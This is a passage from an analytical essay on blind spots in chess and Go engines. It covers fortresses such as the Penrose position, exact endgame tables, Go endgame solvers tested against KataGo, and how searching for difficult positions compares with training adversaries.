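In the right-hand position, for example, Rybka, one of the strongest engines at the time, evaluated White's advantage at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves.

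In a larger test, Guid and Bratko ran Rybka and Houdini 1.5a to a depth of 20 on 12 positions that Dvoretsky's manual classifies as fortresses. In all 12, both engines' scores stayed practically the same beyond some depth, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's.

All 12 test positions were fortresses, so the test shows that fortresses produce flat scores but not how often a detector would give false alarms in won positions. Two other examples in the paper show that false alarms happen. In one, White seems unable to get through but can win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. Under its normal settings, Rybka didn't choose the first sacrifice even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first at depth 17. Its score had started well below those of the other moves but kept rising, while theirs stayed flat.

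They therefore suggest examining every move when the score is flat and looking for one whose score is still rising. Examining every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on their computer, which is fast enough for analysis but would use a lot of time in a game if the engine had to do it often.

The other false alarm involves a king and rook against a lone king, an ending that beginners learn to win. An older version of Rybka gave every won position in this ending the same score, 4.92, when it searched four half-moves or more. With a search of ten half-moves and no endgame tables, it failed to win 19 of 100 games within the fifty-move limit. With a search of only two half-moves, it avoided this fault and won every game. The score was flat because Rybka's evaluation was crude. Guid and Bratko use this example to explain why scores need to reflect progress, but it also shows that a detector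 can't tell from a flat score alone whether the defender has a fortress or the evaluation is crude.

They gave no numerical threshold for "flat" and left a full algorithm and a test on a larger sample to later work. Their method does find positions that the DeepMind puzzle generator would tend to miss, because shallow and deep searches may give a fortress the same wrong score.

### Fortresses and Leela's search

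Guid and Bratko thought MCTS might be able to detect fortresses, although the strongest chess engines of 2012 didn't use it. Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster, tested this on Leela in *Chess fortresses, a causal test for state of the art symbolic [neuro] architectures* (2021). He collected fortresses, made variations by adding or removing pieces, and ran several Leela networks on them.

According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best network failed to solve all the positions with a million simulations. In many cases Leela searched the right move too little. Considering several of its top moves instead of only the first, and guiding it through the stages of the solution, improved the results. In other cases Leela found the right move but misjudged the position. These failures match the two faults described earlier, a low prior and a wrong value.

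### The Penrose position

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, presented a position meant to show a difference between people and chess computers. White is to move, and the game should be a draw.

```
. . . . . . . .
p . . . . . . .
k p P . . . . .
q r p . b . . .
r p P . . b . .
p P . . . . b .
P . . . K . . .
. . . . . . . .
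```

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but only the bishops can move. They all stand on dark squares, while White's king and pawns are all on light ones. White can therefore keep moving the king between light squares, and the bishops can never check it or attack a pawn. White's other legal moves, capturing either rook or pushing the c-pawn, all let Black's pieces out and lose.

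Like Michael Dennis's hand-built Go board, this position is unlikely to arise in a game. Black started with one dark-squared bishop, so the other two must be promoted pawns.

According to Datta in the newspaper chess column *CHESS#1244*, every engine rates the Penrose position as winning for Black, yet an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws. This is probably because White's bad moves lose material or the pawn barrier soon enough for the engine's search to detect. It wrongly scores the drawing moves as losing for White, but it scores the alternatives even lower.

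Zahavy and colleagues varied the position to find out what triggers the misjudgement, and checked each variant with a web version of Stockfish running below full strength.

| Version of the position | Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|
| One black bishop | Correct |
| Two black bishops | Wrong |
| One black bishop and three extra black pawns | Correct |
| One black bishop and four extra black pawns | Wrong |
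| A third rook instead of the queen, one black bishop | Correct |
| A third rook instead of the queen, two or three black bishops | Wrong |
| No black queen, three bishops on each side | Correct |
| No black queen, nine white bishops against three | Wrong: White winning |

They suggest that Stockfish errs once the material advantage passes some threshold. Most of the rows fit, but Stockfish got the version with one bishop and three pawns right and the version with two bishops wrong, even though the material is worth about the same. The type of material may matter as well as the amount. A single short search of each version can't settle this.

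The version with nine white bishops can't be reached in a legal game, because White would have had to promote eight pawns and three white pawns are still on the board. It is useful for showing that Stockfish doesn't simply favour Black, but it isn't evidence about positions that arise in play.

### How engines scored on 53 positions

The full Penrose set has 53 positions. Twenty-nine are the Penrose position, a second position by Penrose with a similar idea, and variations on both. Another 18 are blocked positions that the team composed, and six come from earlier writing on fortresses. An engine gets a position right if its evaluation after searching is within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The set therefore tests whether an engine evaluates positions accurately, not whether it would choose a bad move.

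In the table, a short search means 2 minutes for Stockfish and Crystal and one million simulations for AlphaZero. A long search means 20 minutes for Stockfish and Crystal and 100 million simulations for AlphaZero. Joseph Ellis derived Crystal from Stockfish and added code for detecting fortresses.

| Engine | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
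| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

AlphaZero got only about two more positions right with 100 times as much search. Stockfish 15 got nearly eight more right with ten times as much, so a longer search does correct some of these evaluations. With a long search, Stockfish 15 also did much better than Stockfish 8. The Computer Chess Index (2026) dates Stockfish 8 to 2016 and Stockfish 15 to 2022.

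However, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87%, far more than any of these engines. The low scores are good evidence that the engines overrate material in blocked positions, but a higher score wouldn't show that an engine recognises blockades, because it might simply predict draws more often. Only the other seven positions, which are wins or losses, can help distinguish these explanations. Stockfish wrongly evaluated one of them as a draw, although White can win by capturing pawns with the king and then advancing the g-pawn.

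### A team of AlphaZero players

Steingrimsson suggested that a group of players with different skills might solve more fortresses than a single player. Zahavy and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training ten AlphaZero players together. The players share one network, which receives a label identifying the player it should act as. Player 0 trains only on the results of games. The other nine also earn a bonus for putting their pieces on squares where the most similar player doesn't usually put them. The bonus disappears once two players differ enough, so that playing well remains worthwhile.

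The ten players together played as many training games as the ordinary AlphaZero they were compared with. None of them trained on the test positions.

Each player searches the puzzle position separately, and a rule then chooses one player's answer. The rule used for the main results chooses the player with the lowest estimate among those close to the highest, which guards against an overoptimistic player. The researchers also counted how often at least one player was right, but always choosing a correct player would require already knowing the solution.

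With 100 million simulations, the results on the 53 positions were:

| Player or team | Average number right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | 24.0 |
| Player 0 | 26.7 |
| Team, answer chosen by the rule | 26.3 |
| At least one of the ten players right | 29.0 |

Some members of the team correctly evaluated two of the Penrose positions that the ordinary AlphaZero got wrong. But the rule for choosing an answer did no better than always using player 0's answer. On 200 hard positions from a computer chess forum, the rule raised the share solved from 68% to 78%.

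The gain from 24 to 29 is also hard to interpret, because ten players get ten chances at a question with only three possible answers. A fair comparison would give one player ten separate searches. Zahavy and colleagues made this comparison on Lichess puzzles, and the varied team solved more than the single player, but the evidence that variety helps on the fortresses is modest.

### Training on the positions themselves

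Zahavy and colleagues improved the evaluations far more by starting half of AlphaZero's self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the answers. David Wu used the same method, with a much smaller share of the games, to teach KataGo about cyclic groups. In a smaller training run, AlphaZero got about 4% of the Penrose set right before the change and 96% after it.

The remaining errors disappeared when the team started some games with part of the fifty-move count already used up. If the count starts at 80 half-moves, the draw is only 20 half-moves away. Because these games end sooner, the network can learn much more easily that neither side will make progress.

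This shows that AlphaZero can learn to evaluate the Penrose positions by trial and error, so they aren't beyond computation. It doesn't show that AlphaZero learned what a fortress is, because it was tested on the positions it had trained on. The researchers therefore ran two further experiments:

- They trained on 36 positions chosen at random and tested on the other 17. AlphaZero got 15 right.
- They trained on everything except the original Penrose position and its variations, then tested on those 17. AlphaZero got two right.

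Zahavy and colleagues take the first result as a sign that AlphaZero generalises well to familiar kinds of position. But a program that always predicted a draw would also be expected to get about 15 out of 17. The second result is more informative because 15 of those 17 positions were draws too. AlphaZero had evidently learned neither a blanket rule that blocked positions are drawn nor a general understanding that carried over to a new kind of blockade. KataGo had similar trouble with new shapes of cyclic group after training on older ones.

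### Leela's fortress against Stockfish

Most of the Penrose set is artificial, but engines also misjudge fortresses in their own games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Leela and Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship. Leela was using a 190-million-parameter transformer that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. It had a lost position but set up a fortress and drew.

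At one point in the game, only a king move to g7 holds the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions from there and scored its own advantage at seven pawns. Its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and a score of three corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The game could last that long because captures or pawn moves restarted the fifty-move count.

A larger network of the same type, with 240 million parameters, evaluated this position much better without search. It gave the king move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76% and a loss at 22%. A transformer's direct links between distant squares may help it recognise that a whole line of pawns is closed. But the improvement could also come from training, since this network trained on a large number of self-play games and Monroe and Chalmers didn't compare it with a convolutional network on fortresses.

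They also trained the network and chose the example, so one game doesn't show how often Leela judges fortresses correctly. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says that Leela does no better than Stockfish on the blocked positions it discusses. Both accounts can be true, because the networks may differ and a network can recognise one blockade but miss another.

### When a misjudged fortress costs points

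Once a fortress is in place, the result is a draw whatever score the engine reports. Stockfish's score of plus seven in the position against Leela therefore did no harm, provided Stockfish didn't take risks to force a win. But if Leela's earlier position was lost, Stockfish blundered by letting Leela build the fortress. Misjudging the fortress could easily have caused that blunder, since an engine that scores a fortress as winning has no reason to prevent it.

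The capture of Hazai's queen shows the same connection more clearly, because it led to a draw when White had an alternative that is known to win. An engine can even lose by avoiding a draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

One variation of the Penrose position could lead to a similar loss. White has a bishop and a d-pawn in the barrier, and Black must play accurately to draw. Zahavy and colleagues report that Stockfish doesn't detect the danger. In a later position with the same idea, it still rates Black as winning although White can force mate in five moves, starting with a d-pawn push.

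An engine can also lose points as the defender by failing to aim for a fortress. In a game of William Rudolph's, White sacrifices a bishop and advances the pawns with consecutive checks until they seal the board. If an engine misjudges the final position, it counts the lost bishop but not the fortress, so its evaluation doesn't favor the sacrifice. Zahavy and colleagues put this game in a separate set of 15 problems that test whether an engine finds the right moves. In nine of them, the goal is a draw. With a long search, Stockfish 15 solved about half of the set and AlphaZero 30%. The set also includes Plaskett's Puzzle and other problems about winning, so these figures don't measure performance on fortresses alone.

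Trapped pieces can mislead Stockfish even when the rest of the board is open. In another championship game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela advanced a pawn to trap a white rook on b3. Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, after the engine had searched hundreds of millions of positions, and Leela won. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn so that the rook could escape, the probability that their largest network assigned to the trapping move fell from 37% to about 5%.

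### Whether detection is worth its cost

According to a comment on the LessWrong post, Stockfish's developers have paid little attention to fortresses because they accept a change only after it passes a long series of games between versions of Stockfish, and fortresses are rare in those games. Code that detects fortresses therefore gains few points, and it may complicate the engine or slow it down in other positions.

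A rough calculation supports this. Suppose Stockfish loses half a point to misjudged fortresses in one game out of 500. Its average score would fall by 0.001 points per game, which between equal opponents is worth about 0.7 Elo. A perfect fortress detector would gain at most that much, and a small loss of speed could cancel the gain.

Crystal's results suggest that making a slightly weaker Stockfish without the problem is harder than the commenter thinks. Crystal is close to such an engine, and with two minutes per position it got about 29 of the 53 right, compared with 22 for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, the difference shrank to one position, and Crystal still misjudged 22. Crystal also prunes fewer lines than Stockfish, so its fortress code may not account for the whole gain at two minutes.

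The reply on LessWrong accepts that this weakness can probably be fixed, but describes it as a symptom of a larger one. It says that Stockfish evaluates a position piece by piece, whereas a person can understand the whole arrangement at once. "Piece by piece" isn't literally true, because Stockfish's neural network combines information about different pieces, but the reply does explain why a detector for known blockades might not help with a new one.

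The weakness matters less in tournaments, where 0.7 Elo is hardly worth a programmer's time, than in analysis, where recommending the capture of Hazai's queen is a serious fault. Guid and Bratko recommended their method mainly for correspondence chess and composing studies, where people have time to question a high score that doesn't rise.

### Stockfish and Leela in 2025 and 2026

Some of Stockfish's recent changes may help with fortresses. Chessify's *Stockfish 18 available for online analysis*, an announcement from a company that sells engine analysis, lists better fortress detection among the improvements in the January 2026 version. The website Chess Analysis attributes this improvement to correction history, a method that adjusts the engine's evaluation of a position using errors the search has found in similar positions. This could plausibly help in a blocked position, because if the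 search reaches a draw in some lines, the engine can lower its scores for other positions with the same pawns. It would help less if no line came near a draw.

The official announcements of Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 don't include results on a set of fortresses. They report gains over the previous version of up to 46 Elo for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, but these gains were measured in ordinary games, where fortresses hardly affect the overall score.

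Leela's networks have also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer with 191 million parameters made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size did. Versions of Leela with such transformers finished ahead of Stockfish in three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship. The design lets the network adjust how strongly it connects distant squares according to the position. The paper gives closed positions, where those connections matter less, as one reason for this design. The network also receives the fifty-move count as an input, although early experiments with this and other extra inputs showed no effect on performance.

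These changes make it plausible that the 2026 engines would beat Stockfish 15's score of 57% on the Penrose set. But a higher score would show that they recognise fortresses only if they also did well on similar-looking positions in which a breakthrough wins.

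## Endgames where the exact answer is known

In most of the cases so far, the right answer came from human analysis or a stronger engine, either of which can be wrong. For some endgames, a program can compute the exact result. That settles whether a move was a blunder, even if nobody can explain in simple terms why.

### Chess endgame tables

A chess endgame table lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. Programs build the table backwards, starting from the positions in which the player to move is checkmated. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until they settle no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead into other tables, so programs must build those tables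 first. Many tables also give the number of half-moves to checkmate.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to check Leela version 0.27. They tested positions with three or four pieces, including kings, in which only some legal moves preserve the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it was a blunder in the sense used here, so the engine didn't have to find the fastest win.

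Leela's strong network blundered on five of 54,031 three-piece positions without search and on none with 400 visits. The table gives its blunders in six four-piece endings, in which each side has a king and one other piece. The figures for 1,600 visits come from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the thesis on which the paper is based.

| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
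|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across these endings, Leela blundered in about one position in 430 without search and one in 230,000 with 1,600 visits. Training mattered more than search. An early network with little training made about 80,000 blunders with 1,600 visits, while the strong network made about 48,000 without search.

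Haque also tested a random 1% of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network blundered in 1.86% of these positions without search and 0.03% with 1,600 visits. These rates are much higher than with four pieces, but Haque chose this ending partly because it is difficult, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of adding one piece.

The longest wins aren't necessarily the hardest to start. In the position with the longest win in this five-piece table, checkmate takes 131 half-moves. Leela's network preferred a winning first move there, and the search kept choosing it. Without search, the network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate is rare in the table. This may be because fewer such positions appeared in its training games, but nobody counted them.

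### Stockfish in the same kind of test

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29 and added five-piece endings in which Black has only a king and a pawn. Without search, Stockfish blundered in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The table shows the five groups of positions in which Stockfish had the most trouble.

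| Ending | Correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Win | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Rook against pawn | Draw | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The comparison with Leela is less reliable than it appears in the table. Stockfish has no policy network, and the paper doesn't explain how Stockfish chose moves without search. Both engines also ran at a rating setting of 2850. If that setting used Stockfish's built-in strength limit, which deliberately makes it choose weaker moves, some of these blunders are artificial.

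In four of the endings, the researchers then let each engine search 400 nodes, or positions. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 nodes is very few for Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues had to give it about 81,000 nodes to match Leela at 400. In actual games, both engines can also look up positions in the tables if the user has installed them.

Sadmine and colleagues were surprised by Stockfish's mistakes with queen and rook against a pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. They find this worrying because human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. However, they don't report which moves Stockfish chose. Taking the pawn may sometimes have been the mistake, because the game is a draw by stalemate if the black king is then left with no legal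 move and isn't in check.

These tests check one move at a time, so an engine could pass every test and still fail to win. For example, an old version of Rybka let the fifty-move limit run out with king and rook against king, even though each of its moves may have kept the position won.

### When more search makes the move worse

More search nearly always helped Leela, but in a few positions the network's first choice was right and the search replaced it with a blunder. In one of these, White wins by pushing the pawn two squares to d4.

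```
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . p .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
K . . . . . . .
. . . P . . . .
. k . . . . . .
```

Each pawn needs five moves to promote. If White starts pushing its pawn at once, both sides get a queen and it is White's turn. White then checks from d3, c3 and a1. The last check forces the black king off the bottom row, and White's queen captures the black queen on g1. If White moves the king to b3 first, Black promotes first and the game is a draw.

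Leela's network gave d4 a prior of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, so without search Leela played d4, the winning move. With 400, 800 or 1,600 visits, it chose the king move. The value network rated the positions after both moves as close to a draw, and at first the search found slightly better values after the king move. At about 2,200 visits, the search reached positions after both promotions, which the value network rated as almost certain wins. From about 2,700 visits on, Leela chose d4 again.

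If the value network underrates the positions that follow the right move, a high prior on that move helps only early in the search, because average values outweigh priors as the search gets longer.

The error can persist through much more search. Haque describes a five-piece position in which White is in check and has two winning replies and three drawing ones. Leela chose a winning reply with up to 36 visits, a drawing one from 37 to 80,187 visits, and the other winning reply after that. Testing only at 400 and 1,600 visits would make search appear to have no effect, although Leela chooses a winning reply with either a much shorter or a much longer search.

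Haque and colleagues conclude that a deep enough search overcame this problem in the endgames they analysed. That fits their examples, but they extended the search in only a few positions.

### Solving a Go endgame in parts

Captures simplify a chess game as it goes on, whereas a Go board mostly fills up, so tables like these can't cover the end of a game on a full-sized board. But late in a Go game, safe stones often divide the board into separate areas where a move in one doesn't affect the score in another. Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, describe a solver that uses this:

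1. It identifies stones that can't be captured and territory that is already secure.
2. It treats each remaining area as a separate local game.
3. It searches each area for every useful sequence, including those in which one player moves several times in a row, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere.
4. It scores the finished local positions and works backwards to the value of each area.
5. It compares the moves available in all the areas and picks an optimal one for the whole board.

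Searching each area separately takes far less work because the solver doesn't have to search every order in which the players could switch between areas. In an example from *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 2000) with six areas and 20 unsettled points, the solver searched 48 positions, compared with about 464 million for an ordinary alpha-beta search of the full board.

The solver uses each move's incentive to choose between areas. The incentive is how much the move improves the position for the player who makes it. The invented example below shows a corridor of four empty points that White can enter from the left. O is White, X is Black, and all the stones are safe.

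```
O X X X X X
O . . . . X
O X X X X X
```

If Black plays at the left end, Black keeps three points of territory. If White plays there, a corridor of three empty points remains, and the players face the same choice again. A simple estimate of the original corridor's value is the average of these two outcomes. A move by either side then gains half the difference between them.

| Empty points | Black closes it | White enters it | Average | Gain from a move |
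|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.125 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.125 | 3.0625 | 0.9375 |

For a corridor of n points, the gain is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A longer corridor is always more urgent, but the difference soon becomes tiny and is only about 0.002 between nine points and ten.

The solver keeps the whole tree of possible results for an area instead of reducing the area to an average, because the best order of play can depend on what else is on the board. For the same reason, it can't always rank two incentives. If one move's incentive is at least as good as every other move's, that move is optimal and the solver plays it without further search. Otherwise, the solver searches among the moves that no other move beats.

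### KataGo against the solver

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used a solver of this kind to test KataGo 1.12.4 on 22 endgame problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White is to move in every problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. Three further sets came from these problems:

- The modified problems have the same local values, but with areas separated clearly enough for the solver to prove them independent.
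- The perfect games contain 126 positions from games that the solver played against itself, starting from nine modified problems.
- The C.11 subsets contain 371 positions from simplified versions of the largest problem, with some of its areas already settled.

The strong network, which was among KataGo's strongest in October 2022, had 18 blocks, and the weak one had 6. The table shows how often KataGo chose an optimal move, averaged over five runs.

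| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, whereas positions in these sets often have four to ten. There are also fewer areas left to compare as the games go on.

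KataGo, using the strong network, then played the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, taking White, the winning side. It won 109 games (90.8%), while the solver won all 120 as White. The paper reports that KataGo used 500 visits per move in these matches, but the thesis it is based on, *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), reports 100. KataGo won all of its matches from the C.11 subsets.

The 90.8% is lower than the 98.3% for single moves because keeping a half-point win can take many correct moves in a row. It is also a rough figure, because the 120 positions come from only nine games and the same late mistake could make KataGo lose from several earlier starting points.

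KataGo was worse at finding the move with the best incentive than at keeping the best result. In the C.11 subsets where one incentive beat all the others, the strong network with 100 visits always kept the best result but chose a best-incentive move only 73.8% of the time. Its other moves weren't blunders, because KataGo could take a slightly smaller gain and still get the best result. But they suggest that it often found a winning move without ranking the local moves correctly.

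### Problems C.3 and C.11

In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is at K1. KataGo never chose it, even in searches of more than 200,000 visits. Depending on the length of the search, it played J13, E5 or F11, all of which lose.

KataGo's value estimates were a larger problem than its prior for K1. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Müller, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), reports priors of 10% for K1 and 35%, 17% and 11% for the three losing moves. By the earlier rough calculation, a move with a 10% prior gets its first visit almost immediately. But KataGo estimated White's winning chances at around 30% to 34% in a position that White wins with certainty, and it rated K1 and the losing moves similarly. After about 25,600 visits, nearly all the search went to F11.

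The modified version of C.11 fills a 19 by 19 board with 29 separate areas and 89 unsettled points. White has four winning moves: G13, L4, P9 and Q17. KataGo's strong network favoured losing moves at first, then switched to P9 after about 1,600 visits. With more search, the value of P9 fell and KataGo changed to C5, which loses.

KataGo blundered in both C.3 and C.11. It misjudged the position in C.3, but in C.11 it correctly rated White as likely to win. But it rated losing moves in C.11 as highly as winning ones, so it could not reliably choose between them.

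Müller reports that the solver found a 62-move solution to C.11 in 1.1 seconds, after examining only 420 positions in its local searches. KataGo searches the board as a single game, so it would have to compare an immense number of orderings of the same local moves. Even with more visits, it can't cover many of these orderings, and in most of the lines it does reach, it still relies on its network's estimate of an unfinished endgame.

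As search increased to the limit of 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate across both sets of 22 problems first rose and then fell somewhat. Results varied considerably between runs, so part of the fall may be chance. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo finds some of the right moves by luck.

### Long corridors with nearly equal values

Husna and Müller noticed that KataGo made mistakes even in some simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors. They think the network hasn't learned the exact relative values of these moves and often picks a simple capture worth slightly less.

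The corridor calculation shows why this would be hard to learn. A network can estimate the value of every move almost correctly and still rank two moves in the wrong order. Final scores are whole numbers before komi, so an error of a small fraction of a point usually doesn't change the score. In these problems, though, White leads by only half a point, and a slight error in the order of play can give Black the last useful move. The same error would rarely change the result of an ordinary self-play game.

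The examples fit this account but don't establish it. In one problem, the strong network gave a losing capture a much higher prior than the only winning move. Husna and Müller acknowledge that their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain KataGo's difficulty with incentives. Researchers could test the account directly by changing the length of one corridor at a time and recording when KataGo's preferred move changes.

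### What a life-and-death proof adds

Exact solutions also exist for some Go problems in which a group has to live. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (December 2025) proves that a group lives by building a tree with a successful reply to every relevant move by the attacker. A branch ends when the defender has stones that the attacker couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row.

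The solver keeps this tree small by finding the part of the board that the result depends on, called the relevance zone. If the defender's replies work regardless of the stones outside the zone, the solver can ignore the attacker's moves there. The proof then also holds for any other board with the same stones inside the zone.

The solver proved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection by the professional Cho Chikun, with five minutes for each problem. For two of them, it found a valid move other than the one the book gives as the only correct answer. The book rejects one of these moves because it saves the group with less territory, and doesn't mention the other, which also lets the group live. Anyone testing an engine against the book's answers would have marked both moves wrong.

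The study also documents errors by the solver's own small neural network, which was trained for life-and-death problems. In Problem 7, White lives by sacrificing three stones in the corner. After the correct first move, which saves White's group, the network still gave Black a value of 0.99, an almost certain win. Search eventually changed this to −0.95. The network made a similar mistake in Problem 6. Both problems depend on letting the opponent capture some stones and then playing on the points this empties to capture in return. According to the study, such patterns may have been too rare in the training data.

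The researchers didn't test KataGo, so these misjudgements aren't evidence about it. The proofs also establish only the local result that a move saves a group, which may not be the best move in the whole game.

### How natural the positions are

A chess table gives every legal position equal weight, including many that no sensible game would reach. Leela's one blunder in 230,000 positions is therefore an exact count for the table, but not an estimate of how often Leela would blunder in games. The pawn race is a natural position, and a club player can follow the winning line once shown it. Many other wins in the tables take dozens of precise moves and have no explanation a person could easily check.

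The Go problems are artificial in a different way. Müller notes that their local fights are realistic, but their areas are fully independent, their territories are completely safe and their boards have almost no ko. Real endgames usually mix such areas with stones that are still in danger. The boards that Lan and colleagues used differ from recorded games by only one or two added stones, so Husna's view that the endgame problems are more practical than those boards is debatable.

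The Go blunders are also much harder to see than a failed ladder or a dying loop. In problem C.3, for example, F11 only leaves White half a point short. Even top players can miss a difference this small. According to Husna, Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from a prepared endgame position, then swapped colours and won again from the other side.

Experts can also overestimate an engine until they have a solution to compare it with. Husna and Müller cite awari, a board game played with seeds. Two leading programs were thought to play almost perfectly until researchers solved the game in 2002 and found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

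## Searching for positions compared with training an opponent

An exact solver can prove that a move was a blunder, but not that an opponent could bring the engine to that position. Wins by a trained adversary prove that an opponent can beat the engine in ordinary play, though someone still has to go through the games to find the losing moves.

### The two problems

Let V(s) be the result of position s under perfect play, from the engine's side: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the engine moves from s to t, the move costs

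L(s) = V(s) − V(t).

L(s) is 0 if the engine's move in position s is sound and 2 if the move turns a win into a loss. In position search, a researcher chooses a set of allowed positions and looks for the one with the largest L(s). To find misjudgements instead, the researcher looks for the largest distance between the engine's estimate and the true value V(s). Since V is usually unknown, the researcher also needs a judge to estimate it.

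Training an adversary means searching for a strategy that beats the engine as often as possible from the opening position. This requires no judge, because the rules decide who won a finished game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* relates this to the engine's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than perfect play guarantees. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, but any adversary's results give a lower bound on it. If the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate came equally from both colours, its average result was 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Perfect play by both sides would average 0, so KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum of 1.

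A simple sum connects the two problems. The engine's own moves can only lower V, and the opponent's moves can only raise it, so in any finished game

engine's result = V(opening) − total cost of the engine's moves + total cost of the opponent's moves.

Suppose a chess game starts from a drawn position, the opponent makes a losing mistake, and the engine later turns its win into a loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the engine's result is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. Unless the engine started from a lost position, an adversary can therefore win only if the engine blunders at least once. But a blunder in the allowed set of positions helps an opponent only if the engine's own moves lead to that position, so an adversary in effect searches only the positions that the engine helps it reach.

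The two methods also need different kinds of access. To search for positions, a researcher must be able to set up any board and ask the engine for a move. Training an opponent requires a fixed copy of the engine and a very large number of games. The Go adversary also used KataGo's policy network during its search, sampling KataGo's moves from it while choosing its own by the ordinary selection rule.

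### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of positions | Naturalness | Judge | Search method | Strongest setting tested | Effect of more search | Can an opponent force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders | Recorded games, test boards | Near-natural | Reading to the end | None, players noticed | Leela Zero, 1.3 million visits | Usually helps, sometimes very late | Not reliably |
| Added stones | Recorded games plus one or two stones | Near-natural board, altered history | KataGo with 800 visits, amateurs on a sample | Filtered search through each game | KataGo, 50 visits in the main test | Helps | No known way |
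| Dennis's Go board | Built by hand | Artificial | Short proof | None | KataGo, visits not reported | Not reported | Very unlikely |
| Cyclic groups | Adversary's games | Rare, but arise in play | Capture on the board | Trained adversary | KataGo, a billion visits on single positions | Helps slowly, some errors remain | Yes |
| Gift of two stones | Adversary's games | Arise in play | Result under superko | Trained adversary | KataGo, high visit counts | Helps quickly | Yes, at low visits |
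| Chess pairs of equal value | Master games, random boards | Natural to artificial | Contradictory scores | Sampling, genetic algorithm | Stockfish, 15 minutes | Removes most large contradictions | Not tested |
| Deep chess problems | Studies, real and generated puzzles | Plausible to chaotic | Forced mate, deeper search | Composition, trained generator, mutation | Stockfish, about depth 40 | Usually corrects the error | Not tested |
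| Fortresses | Games, studies, variations | Natural to artificial | Human analysis | By hand | AlphaZero, 100 million visits | Helps a little | Seen in games, not shown to be forceable |
| Chess endgames | All positions of a few types | Mostly artificial | Exact tables | Complete check | Leela, 1,600 nodes in the main test | Removes nearly all blunders | Not tested |
| Go endgames | Book problems, solver's games | Realistic parts, artificial boards | Exact solver | By hand | KataGo, over 200,000 visits | Helps at first, then stops | Not tested |

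An opponent might be able to force the positions marked "Not tested" in the last column. In most of these cases, nobody has trained an opponent to try.

### What an adversary leaves unexplored

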